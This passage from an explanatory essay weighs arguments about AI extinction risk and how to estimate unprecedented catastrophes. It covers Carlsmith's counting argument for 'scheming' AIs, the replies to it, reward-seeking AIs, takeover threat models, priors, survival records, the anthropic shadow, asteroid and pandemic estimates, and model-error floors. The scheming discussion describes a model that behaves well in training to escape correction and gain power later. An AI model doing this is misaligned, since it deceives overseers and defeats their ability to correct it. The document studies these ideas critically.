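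We expect Stockfish to win at chess because it has a long record of beating strong players, not because we have counted the possible games. If both players chose their legal moves at random, most games would end in a draw. Stockfish tries to win because its programmers built it to. The example supports the claim that humanity would lose a conflict with a far more capable AI, but not the claim that there would be a conflict. As Lawfare's review of the book explains, Yudkowsky and Soares say that Stockfish "wants" to win in the sense that it defends its pieces, lays traps and exploits mistakes, and they argue that training any mind to succeed also trains it to want things. Even if they are right, we can't infer from this what the mind will want.

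Melting ice is different, because physicists do predict it by counting. They count *microstates*, each of which specifies the position and momentum of every molecule. "A cup with an ice cube in it" covers a huge number of microstates, and "a cup of slightly cooler water" covers far more. To see how many more, take one gram of ice in a large cup of water at 20 °C. Melting it takes 334 joules of heat, which flows from water at 293 kelvin into ice at 273 kelvin. The total entropy, in joules per kelvin, changes by

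ΔS = 334/273.15 − 334/293.15 ≈ 0.083

Dividing this by Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³, gives the natural logarithm of the factor by which melting multiplies the number of microstates. That factor is about e^(6 × 10²¹), a number with more than two billion trillion digits.

Physicists have good reasons to weight microstates equally, and without them this count would be worth no more than a list of starship scenarios. Liouville's theorem, a result about the laws of motion, implies that a set of microstates keeps the same volume as its members change over time, provided we measure volume in positions and momenta. This singles out one way of measuring, which nothing did for the cubes, and it means that most of a huge region can't end up inside a tiny one. Collisions also keep the molecules from staying near any particular arrangement. Philosophers still argue about how far these facts justify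 equal weights, but predictions based on those weights agree with measurements of pressure, heat capacity and much else.

The prediction also depends on facts about the surroundings. In a freezer at −10 °C, the sign of ΔS reverses, and the same kind of count predicts that water will freeze. If someone sealed the Earth off from sunlight and waited long enough, equal weights would correctly predict that everyone dies. But sunlight keeps the Earth's surface far from the state that such a count predicts, so we can't use the count to forecast the next century.

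A forecast about AI goals would need corresponding support:

| What makes the forecast about ice sound | What a forecast about AI goals would need |
|---|---|
| Physicists know what a microstate is | A precise description of the possible inner workings of a trained AI |
| The laws of motion single out a way to weight microstates | Weights that follow from how training works |
| Nearly all the weight is on melted ice | Nearly all the weight on goals that lead to extinction, under the training methods that developers will use |
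| Experiments confirm predictions made with these weights | Successful predictions about the goals of AI systems that people can already test |

Nobody has a theory of AI training that does all this. The book's easy call could still be right without one, but we can't be as certain of it as we are that ice will melt.

### Carlsmith's count of goals

On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why an AI might not end up wanting what its developers trained it to pursue. They imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. It might come to care about moving its arm in smooth patterns, about approving looks, about bright colours, or most likely about a mixture of many things. Any of these would get the barn painted during training, but they could lead to very different behaviour in a much more capable AI.

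Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives a more careful version. He is interested in a model that performs well in training as a way of gaining power later, which he calls *scheming*. Suppose that developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during each training episode. His argument runs:

1. A model that scores well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. It has to value gold coins, or something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself.
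2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. Whether it wants paperclips, staples or happiness, it has a reason to collect the coins now, so that nobody changes its goal before it gains power.
3. In this sense, more schemers than non-schemers score well.
4. Other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The second step assumes that scheming works. Carlsmith doubts this in places, since training might keep changing the model's goal no matter how well the model behaves, and the model might gain power too late or too rarely for it to be worth waiting for.

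Carlsmith calls the full inference the strict counting argument and doesn't accept it, because it treats training as a random draw in which every high-scoring model is equally likely. He observes that most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, but factories build cars. He also imagines guessing where Bob had dinner. If the area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, weighting the restaurants equally gives a 91% chance that he ate Chinese food. But if Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters, and if we don't know what he prefers, we may be tempted to weight the cuisines equally instead.

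To show how quickly selection can overcome a count, Carlsmith supposes that there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of training can cut the set of remaining goals in half, 100 extra steps are enough to cancel this ratio, and a very large training run might have more than a million steps. As odds,

schemer : non-schemer = 2¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ : 1

after k steps that each halve the schemers' share relative to the others. With k = 110, the odds are 1 to 1,024. He made up the 2¹⁰⁰, and the calculation works only if the steps remove schemers in particular. A step that discards schemers and non-schemers in equal proportion leaves the odds where they were. Since a schemer tries to behave in training as a non-schemer would, its scores may not give it away, and the selection would have to come from some other difference, such as the extra reasoning that scheming requires.

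Carlsmith finds a hazy counting argument persuasive. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so without a strong reason to think that training won't produce one, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this is "unprincipled and informal". He also suspects that it may seem compelling partly because people around him talk about scheming so much, which isn't evidence for it. In *Summing up "Scheming AIs" (Section 5)*, he says that a fairly large part of the overall case for expecting schemers rests on some version of the counting argument.

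He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a model that is somewhat better than human, pursues goals coherently, and understands its own situation. He thinks the risk is higher for more powerful models, and that developers could reduce it fairly simply, for example by training on shorter tasks.

### The overfitting parallel

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would wrongly lead us to expect neural networks to *overfit*, meaning to get their training examples right but fail on new ones. A network must compute a fairly specific function to succeed on new examples, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything outside the training set. There are therefore far more ways to overfit, so by Carlsmith's reasoning training should produce a network that does.

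They work this out for a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so there are 19,999¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign an answer to every problem. The network saw only 992 problems in training. If it were equally likely to compute any function that fits those 992, it would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each of the others right, but such networks do learn to add.

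Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the bad functions. The researchers rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out examples and got networks with nearly perfect training scores that did no better than chance on new examples. Many of these had parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) close to those of a normally trained network that got 98.5% of new examples right. Ordinary training therefore found a good solution even though there were many bad ones nearby.

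Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, which they reject because it gives contradictory answers when the same possibilities are described differently. They think the hazy version also fails, since there are also "lots of ways" to overfit. In a memo on TurnTrout inspired by a draft of their essay, the researcher Alex Turner worries that activists in Washington are asking for policies based on unsound arguments like these.

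The parallel is strong evidence against the strict argument, because it shows that training can avoid bad solutions even when they are the overwhelming majority, but it is weaker evidence against the hazy argument. Someone who knew nothing about how networks behave could reasonably have given overfitting substantial weight, as many experts did, and then changed their mind after seeing the results. Those results show that networks succeed on new examples of the same kind of task. A schemer could also add four-digit numbers correctly, and in one sense its goal generalises too, because it pursues the same thing before and after it gains power.

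Belrose and Pope also conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of counting arguments can't support that figure, because refuting an argument for a high probability doesn't show that the probability is low. If it did, Cowen's objection would work after all. To support the 0.1% figure, they need evidence that training disfavours schemers, which they give only briefly. For instance, they say that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape.

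### Counting with the right weights

Several commenters on the essay defended a corrected count that weights each solution by how strongly training favours it. One version counts settings of a network's parameters instead of functions. Suppose the parameters amount to 100 bits. A function that depends on only ten of them leaves 90 free, so 2⁹⁰ settings produce it, while only one setting produces a function that needs all 100. Weighting all settings equally therefore gives simple functions far more weight. In the addition example, an arbitrary table of answers takes about 179 megabytes to specify, whereas the rule for addition takes a few lines. The corrected count predicts that networks will generalise, so the objection about overfitting no longer applies to it.

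One commenter argued that a preference for simplicity still favours misaligned goals, because "pursue whatever goal happens to be stored here" is a short specification. If random leftovers fill the storage space, the result will almost certainly be a goal nobody intended. On this view, the count of possible goals and the preference for simplicity are two ways of stating the same thing.

But this assumes that an AI has a separate place for a goal, which the rest of the system then serves. Belrose and Pope doubt it. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Even with an enormous number of plans, they say, the system would pick an odd one that fools the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, rather than blackmail the hospital into cancelling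 all surgery. It would fail at its task without attempting a takeover. The example is less reassuring about an AI that represents a goal explicitly and works out how to achieve it, like a person who wants to be in New York and books a flight.

Training might favour speed as well as simplicity, because computing time is limited. A schemer has to spend some of that time keeping track of the truth, its cover story and its chances of escape. Carlsmith guesses that this extra work outweighs any advantage a schemer gets from having a simpler goal, and he suggests that developers could make it a greater handicap by putting models under time pressure. The commenter who defended the count replied that anyone discussing a powerful AI has already assumed it can plan and deceive, so the rarity of those abilities no longer counts against scheming.

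*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a LessWrong post that starts from Bertrand's chords, compares descriptions of AI minds to map projections. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on some maps, and friendly goals may likewise look more or less common depending on how we describe a mind. One reader replied that friendly goals are rare under almost any description, unless someone adds a lot of specific information in their favour. The author answered that very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet legs are common because natural selection repeatedly favours them.

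Training can also add the specific information the reader had in mind, since human writing and feedback contain a great deal of it. The reader accepted that training makes a difference, and illustrated this with what they called the first numbers that came to mind. They gave a random superintelligent network a 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ chance of being friendly. Starting from a network trained on human text raised this to perhaps 20%, and further training raised it to perhaps 50%. So even in this defence of counting, the count has almost no effect on the final figure.

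### Resources as a reason for conflict

A case for doom can also rest on a mechanism. Computing power, money and freedom from interference are useful for almost any large, long-term project, so an AI with such a project would have a reason to acquire them, whether it wanted paperclips or proofs of theorems. Humans use resources and might switch the AI off. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, the AI kills people as a side effect of pursuing something else, and doesn't need to hate them.

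This is an improvement on counting because it can survive a change of weights. For any set of possible goals,

P(AI seeks power) = sum over goals of P(goal) × P(AI seeks power | goal)

If the second factor is at least 90% for every goal on the list, the total is at least 90%, however we distribute probability among the goals. Similarly, we can predict that a chess engine will protect its queen without knowing its plan, because the queen is useful in nearly every plan.

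The second factor isn't high for every goal, though. An AI that only wants to answer today's questions with the tools it has been given would gain little from conquering the world, and the same is true of one that wants to stay under human control. Most people have goals and never try to seize power. So we still have to assign weights, but to a few broad classes of goals instead of countless individual ones. We need to know how likely training is to produce goals that are ambitious, reach far into the future and leave out human welfare. We also need to know whether the AI could win, and whether it would gain more from killing people than from trading with them. Evidence can bear on each of these questions, which makes the mechanism a better basis for a forecast than the rarity of friendly goals.

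### How closely AI goals follow training

Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence that training misses its target is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans to reproduce, but people now use contraception, crave ice cream and don't queue to donate sperm. On the website they report an informal online poll that asked more than 1,500 people whether they would pay a superbeing one dollar to put one of their chromosomes into each of a million children born next year. Since a person has 46 chromosomes, this is genetically equivalent to having about 21,739 children, yet 48.9% said no. They advise against taking the poll too seriously, because the respondents weren't a representative sample and some may have distrusted the superbeing.

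The comparison with evolution shows that selection for one thing can produce minds that want another, but not how often this happens when the trainer can see it coming. Our ancestors never encountered sperm banks, so evolution couldn't select for how they responded to them, whereas AI developers can invent unusual situations and train on them.

An experiment by Langosco and colleagues, raised in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, gives some support to both sides. The researchers trained an AI to play a video game in which it had to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. But when the researchers moved the coin to random places in a couple of percent of the training episodes, it learned to go for the coin. A huge number of strange goals would also have fitted the new examples, and it learned none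 of them. However, the fix required somebody to know what to vary, and a game-playing system like this has no representation of its own training, so it couldn't have schemed.

The commenter who raised the experiment also pointed to AI assistants, which can follow instructions in other languages even though their instruction training was in English. An opponent argued that unwanted ways of generalising vastly outnumber the wanted ones, even after weighting for which ones networks tend to learn. The first commenter asked why, in that case, the argument doesn't also rule out image recognition, speech synthesis and everything else that works. Someone who relies on a count alone will find that hard to answer. But an assistant may follow instructions well in ordinary use for any of several reasons, and the disagreement is about how it would behave with far more power.

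Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about alien preferences isn't based on evidence and that the pair offer no theory that data could refute. The three critics run an AI company and have a stake in the answer, but their complaint identifies a gap in the comparison with ice, because physicists can check their weights against experiments and Yudkowsky and Soares offer no similar test.

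Carlsmith thinks early training gives non-schemers a head start. A model can't scheme until it understands that it is in training, so until then the only goals that score well are ones connected fairly directly to the reward. Later training may then need only a small correction to reach a non-schemer's goal. On the other hand, there may be so many schemer-like goals that one of them is even closer. If Bob has ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones within ten miles of his house, the nearest is probably Chinese. This wouldn't follow if all the Chinese restaurants were in one distant neighbourhood. Carlsmith notes that schemer-like goals may be bunched together in a similar way, since a model that cares only about the current episode would have to start caring about the far future to adopt any of them.

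Training could also give an AI goals close to the reward instead of the goals developers intended. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers this failure very plausible. Such an AI tries to perform well only where people can check its work, so it is dangerous to rely on for parts of AI development that are hard to check. Redwood also regards these motives as unstable. An AI that starts out selfish and unambitious may develop coordinated, long-term aims after its release, for instance through information that many copies share. If so, even good evidence about an AI's goals at the end of training might not show what it will want a year later.

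## Estimating the probability of something that has never happened

Whether we count futures or goals, we need evidence about how to weight them, and the most familiar kind is a record of past cases. Humans have never gone extinct, and that is some evidence about the risk, because our survival would be surprising if the risk were high. Suppose people have made 100 major inventions and none has killed everyone. If each had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance of surviving all 100 would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If each had a 1% chance, the chance of surviving would be 37%. At 0.1% it would be 90%, and at one in a million it would be 99.99%. So the record almost rules out a 10% risk per invention and leaves 1% quite possible, but we can hardly use it to distinguish 0.1% from one in a million.

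### The rule of succession

Laplace found a way to turn such a record into a single probability. His *rule of succession* assumes that every invention has the same unknown chance p of being fatal and that, before we look at the record, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If s of the first n inventions were fatal, then

P(next one is fatal) = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

With 100 inventions and no fatal ones, this is 1/102, or just under 1%.

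We can derive the 1/102 without calculus. Suppose we draw a line from 0 to 1 and mark p on it at random. Each invention is another random point, and it is fatal if it lands to the left of p, which happens with probability p. After 100 safe inventions, p is the leftmost of 101 points. The next invention is fatal only if its point lands to the left of p, making it the leftmost of 102. Since all 102 points are placed at random in the same way, each is equally likely to be the leftmost, so the chance is 1/102.

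The assumption about p is strong. Assuming an even spread over annual risks made extinction within a century 99% likely in an earlier example, and here the same assumption implies that a run of 100 safe inventions had only a 1 in 101 chance of happening. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1. It changes the formula to (s + ½) / (n + 1), which gives 0.5/101, or about 0.5%.

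Statisticians who would rather not choose a prior can calculate an upper limit instead. They look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 2.95%

If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability p is close to 3/n for large n. This is called the rule of three. For 100 trials, the limit is about 3%, which is an upper limit on p rather than an estimate of it. If p were any higher, 100 trials would pass without the event less than one time in twenty.

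With no fatal cases in the record, the prior largely determines the estimate. The last column below shows what happens if 30 of the 100 cases had gone badly:

| Prior for p | Estimate after 0 in 100 | Estimate after 30 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Even from 0 to 1 | 0.98% | 30.4% |
| Jeffreys | 0.50% | 30.2% |
| Even on a logarithmic scale from one in a million to 1 | 0.11% | 29.7% |
| Half on p = 0 exactly, half even from 0 to 1 | 0.01% | 30.4% |

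The estimates in the last column differ by less than one percentage point, while those in the middle column differ by a factor of about a hundred. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 published estimates of catastrophic risks and makes the general point that priors matter little in most of science, because evidence soon outweighs them, but a great deal for existential risk, where evidence is sparse.

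Even low risks add up over many inventions: with the even prior, the chance that at least one of the next hundred kills everyone is 100/201, or about 50%. All of these calculations also assume that every invention, including the zip fastener, penicillin and AI, has the same chance of ending humanity. Counting a thousand major inventions instead of a hundred lowers the estimate for AI to 1/1002, without any new information about AI.

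### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

Periods of time are easier to count than inventions. If *Homo sapiens* has lasted 200,000 years, the rule of succession gives a probability of about 0.05% for extinction in the next century. The result is almost the same whether we count this record as 200,000 safe years or 2,000 safe centuries.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the survival record to set a limit on all natural risks together, including ones that nobody has discovered. They assume a constant extinction rate μ, which fits the fossil record of many groups of species fairly well. The chance of surviving for t years is then

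P(survive t years) = e^(−μt)

They compare each candidate rate with a very low one, 1 in 100 million a year, under which survival until now was almost certain. A rate is a million times worse at explaining the record when μt is about 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. Dividing 13.8 by 200,000 gives 0.000069, or about 1 in 14,000 a year. A rate is ten times worse when μt is about 2.3, which gives 1 in 87,000 a year. Older starting points give tighter limits:

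| Start of the record | Years survived | Ten times worse than the low rate | A million times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

They conclude that the yearly rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000, or about 0.7% and 0.1% over a century. Calling the second bound probable relies on a prior, because a factor of ten is not enough to convince someone who began with good reason to expect a high rate. *Homo* has survived for two million years, but several of its species have died out, so the genus figures in the bottom row are a better bound on the risk to the whole lineage than on the risk to a single species.

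Snyder-Beattie and colleagues check their limits against other evidence. High estimates of the extinction rate for mammals are around 1.8 per million species-years, or a 1 in 560,000 chance a year for each species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million years. Volcanoes are the least reassuring comparison, because one estimate puts eruptions of over 1,000 cubic kilometres at one every 17,000 years. But people in South Africa thrived before and after the largest eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago.

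None of this covers dangers that our ancestors didn't face. Applied to the 81 years since the first nuclear weapons, the same method shows only that the yearly risk of extinction from them is probably below about 1 in 35. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also make a rough calculation for 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war over Cuba at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, his lower figure implies a 1 in 3,000 risk of extinction that year, more than four times their loosest limit for all natural causes.

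The limits do constrain claims about natural dangers that modern life has made worse. Anyone who gives a natural disease a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year has to explain how modern conditions made that risk at least 14 times greater. There may be such an explanation. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports a warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the survival record doesn't account for how old threats might interact with the weak points of modern civilisation.

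### The anthropic shadow

If humanity had died out 50,000 years ago, nobody would be here to notice, so our record of survival may tell us little about the risk of extinction. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom described this problem in 2005. If intelligent life takes 4.6 billion years to evolve, every observer will find that their planet has lasted that long, even if catastrophes typically sterilise such regions of space every thousand years. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* avoids the problem by using the date of the Earth's formation to limit how frequent such catastrophes could be. If they were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that they are rare.

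Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the effect makes us underestimate natural hazards. Suppose that a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in any million years, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Then the chance that survivors find an eruption in a given million years of their past is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11

The true figure is 5.5 times higher. This factor grows with the deadliness of the eruptions, and it is infinite for events that nobody could survive. The *anthropic shadow* is the region of the past containing catastrophes so severe and so recent that nobody would be here to study them. Ćirković and colleagues think it affects estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and extreme solar flares, to the extent that those estimates rely on traces left on Earth.

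Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether this bias could invalidate their limits. They modelled the emergence of members of a species who can study its past as a single chance event, an event that grows more likely with time, a series of chance steps, or a process of fixed length. In the single-event model, the correction moves the limit of 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000 at worst. If extinction rates were very high, the few species that produced scientists would have done so unusually early, so their scientists would find a short past, but human scientists find a long one.

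The limits fail only if scientists almost never appear early in a species' history. If they always take 200,000 years to appear, every scientist will find that their species has survived at least that long, whatever the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. With an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, a species would have a chance of e⁻²⁰, or about 1 in 485 million, of surviving 200,000 years. (Their paper gives 1 in 200 million, apparently by mistake.) A model that allows for such unlikely survival should also allow for a species that develops science early. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools by 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

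Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed at all. Suppose that we know the chance q of surviving each eruption, and we find k eruptions in n periods. The probability of this record, if each period has a chance p of an eruption, is

P(k eruptions, none fatal | p) = C × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × qᵏ

where C is the number of ways to arrange k eruptions among n periods. The survival factor qᵏ does not contain p, so it multiplies the likelihood of every value of p equally and drops out of Bayes' rule. What remains is the formula for coin tosses, so with a long record the best estimate of p is simply k/n. The general model in *Anthropic Shadow* contains a formula of the same form.

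The figure of 5.5 is correct if we already know that p is 50%. We should then expect to find eruptions in only 1 period out of 11, because we know we survived. But it doesn't follow that someone who finds eruptions in 1 period out of 11 should conclude that p is 50%. Having survived so long is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and this cancels the bias exactly. Thomas makes the same criticism of the corrections by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues and by Tegmark and Bostrom, who take the appearance of observers as given without asking what it shows about the rate of extinction.

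He also imagines a Martian named Jill who studies the Earth's eruptions from a planet with no risk of extinction. She could have watched humanity die out, so survivorship doesn't bias her record, and she can clearly treat our long survival as evidence of safety. A human with the same geological data knows everything relevant that she knows, and so can draw the same conclusion. The argument relies on a disputed principle about when people should match their credences to known chances, but he thinks we also need that principle to reason about ordinary coin tosses.

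*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, reaches the same conclusion with an example involving two guns. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger at your own head and survive. If your survival were no evidence about which gun you had picked, you would have no reason to prefer it for a second round. But if you keep the same gun, your chance of surviving both rounds is about 50%, while if you switch it is about 0.1%, because you have to fire the dangerous gun once. According to the post, the shadow appears only if we regard ourselves as a random sample of observers who live at the same stage of their planet's history, and it is unclear what "the same stage" would mean for aliens. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* argues that both main approaches to reasoning about one's own existence rule out the shadow.

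Surviving the Cold War is therefore evidence that the risk of nuclear catastrophe was not enormous, though the record is too short to show that it was small. Even if critics of the anthropic shadow are wrong, the effect would only mean that we underestimate natural dangers, which would not support calling extinction remote.

### Reference class tennis

A record is useful only if it contains the right cases. Alexander's two records for AI, major inventions and hominids replaced by cleverer successors, put the danger near 0% and near 100%. The rule of succession doesn't resolve the disagreement, because its result also depends on the record chosen. A hundred safe inventions give 1%. Modern humans once shared the planet with at least four other kinds of hominin, including Neanderthals and Denisovans, all now extinct, so the same formula gives 5/6, or 83%. Alexander calls such exchanges *reference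 class tennis*, because each side can always cite another set of cases. For example, a sceptic might cite failed predictions of doomsday, and a worrier might respond with what happened to island birds after rats arrived.

Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. AI is an invention and may also become a cleverer successor, so we can't choose between the two records by membership alone. One way to justify a class is to show that the causes of its past results are also present in the new case. Most inventions were harmless to humanity as a whole because they did nothing without an operator, or did their damage slowly enough for people to respond. Their record is good evidence about AI if AI will share these features, but much of the reason they were harmless will be missing if AI plans and acts without anyone's control. The hominid record is also limited as evidence, because researchers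 still disagree about how far competition, climate and interbreeding explain the disappearance of the Neanderthals, and because Neanderthals did not design and train their successors.

A reference class is also more credible if it predicts results that nobody used to choose it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues could check their survival record against mammals, other hominins and mass extinctions, any of which might have shown that their limits were too low. Neither side in the dispute over reference classes has passed a similar test. They could try one with smaller harms, by asking which features of past technologies would have predicted a million deaths and then checking the answer on technologies left out of the analysis.

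Smaller disasters can also form part of the class directly. Beard and colleagues describe researchers who fit a curve to the sizes of past events and extend it to larger ones. The result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Piers Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that deaths from biological attacks follow a *power law*, under which very large events are rare but far from negligible. Another researcher assumed that deaths from influenza follow an exponential curve, which falls much faster. For example, among outbreaks that kill at least a million people, about 1 in 90 would kill eight billion under a power law with an exponent of 0.5. Under an exponential curve with an average of ten million deaths, the chance would be about e⁻⁸⁰⁰. A modest amount of data on small outbreaks may fit either curve. Neither curve accounts for the last survivors of an epidemic, on remote islands for example,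 being harder to infect than the first victims.

### Asteroids

No asteroid has caused human extinction, but the risk is much easier to estimate than the risk from AI, because large asteroids have hit the Earth before and astronomers can watch the ones still in orbit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list one impact every 500,000 years by an asteroid at least 1 km across, and one every 6 million years by an asteroid at least 5 km across. For asteroids at least 1 km across, that is an average impact risk of 1 in 5,000 per century.

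A causal model gives a better estimate than the average does. An asteroid can hit the Earth only if their orbits meet, and astronomers can use the laws of motion to calculate orbits far ahead. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that astronomers have worked out the paths of 95% of asteroids over 1 km, and they cite a 2020 estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the chance of such an impact in the coming century is 1 in 120,000. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. If none of the tracked asteroids is going to hit, the risk comes only from the other 5%, and 5% of 1 in 5,000 is 1 in 100,000.

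Counting asteroids with telescopes also avoids the dispute about the anthropic shadow, since the number in orbit today doesn't depend on whether earlier ones wiped out our ancestors. Ćirković and colleagues agree that direct searches now matter more than craters for estimating the danger, although they mention a slight possibility that large dark objects remain undetected.

Physics gives a good estimate of the chance of an asteroid impact, but a much poorer one of what people would do afterwards, so the chance of extinction is harder to estimate. Some researchers think that a 1 km asteroid would not even cause a global catastrophe, and that impacts large enough to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen only about once in 15 million years. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) gives an older estimate of 1 in 10 million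 a year for extinction-level impacts. Some scholars think that people would survive even a repeat of the impact that killed the dinosaurs, by an asteroid about 10 km across. Baum, however, would treat any asteroid over 100 metres across as a possible global catastrophe, because nobody knows how well civilisation would cope.

### Engineered pathogens and AI

We have no record of events similar to an engineered pandemic, and no law that predicts one. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider human extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely, while Ord puts the probability as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century. Natural epidemics give some sense of how far a catastrophe can fall short of extinction. Diseases from Europe killed about 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. If 7,000 survivors were enough for humanity to recover, a pathogen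 would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people alive today to cause extinction.

A causal model can connect an unprecedented event to events we have data on. For a pandemic that starts with research on altered influenza viruses, one can multiply the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the chance that it then escapes and spreads. Hospitals and laboratories have some data on each step. But Beard and colleagues found that two groups of researchers using the same simple model of this risk got answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million. Dividing the event into steps showed them what to estimate, but they disagreed about which past accidents were relevant, so they still faced the reference class problem at each step.

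Nuclear war is an intermediate case, since there have been crises and false alarms but no full-scale exchange. In one model cited by Rowe and Beard, the 90% confidence interval for the yearly probability of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia runs from 0.001% to 7%. They warn that such a wide range is no reason to ignore the risk, since its upper end is alarmingly high.

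Estimates for AI catastrophe have the least evidence behind them. The four layers of protection in Cappelen and colleagues' survival stories form a rough causal model, and *What are the odds?* (2025) traces this kind of model to James Reason, a psychologist who studied industrial accidents. A factory can count how often an alarm fails or an inspector misses a crack, but there are no such records of how often people fail to stop a superhuman AI with hostile goals. The figures for the layers therefore come mainly from expert judgement, which can shift with the wording of a question.

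Such a model can still show how much a particular discovery should matter, if its structure is roughly right. The person who gave the four layers a 50, 40, 30 and 20% chance of success put doom at 17%. If strong evidence raised their figure for oversight from 20% to 60%, their estimate of doom would fall to about 8%. For asteroids, the equivalent discovery was that 95% of the large ones have known orbits, which reduced the estimated risk about twentyfold. Astronomers could confirm that with telescopes, but tests of oversight on today's AI systems don't establish whether it would work on much more capable ones.

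## How the chance of a faulty model limits very small probabilities

The estimate of 1 in 120,000 for a large asteroid impact could be wrong, because astronomers may have made a mistake about the orbits or about how many asteroids remain unseen. A small chance of a mistake makes little difference to a figure of that size, but it makes a great deal of difference to an estimate of one in a billion, because people get calculations wrong far more often than once in a billion times.

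Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this into a formula. An expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe X is really giving the probability of X if the argument A behind the calculation is sound. To find the probability of X itself, we also have to allow for the argument being unsound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the calculated risk is one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and we think that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. Then

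P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, which acts as a floor:

| Calculated risk | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.99% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| Zero ("impossible") | 1 in a million |

Allowing for flaws in a calculation nearly always raises a risk estimate as low as one in a billion, because the true risk could be lower by one in a billion at most but higher by far more.

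### How often experts get it wrong

Ord and colleagues use retractions of scientific papers to estimate a realistic value of P(not A). Journals in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research, had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. According to a statistical model they cite, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal's papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher.

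Ord and colleagues identify three ways an estimate can fail: the background theory may be inadequate, the model may leave out something important, or someone may make a mistake in the calculation. When Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, nobody knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from within. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it, and about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Ord and colleagues think 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of error in a simple calculation.

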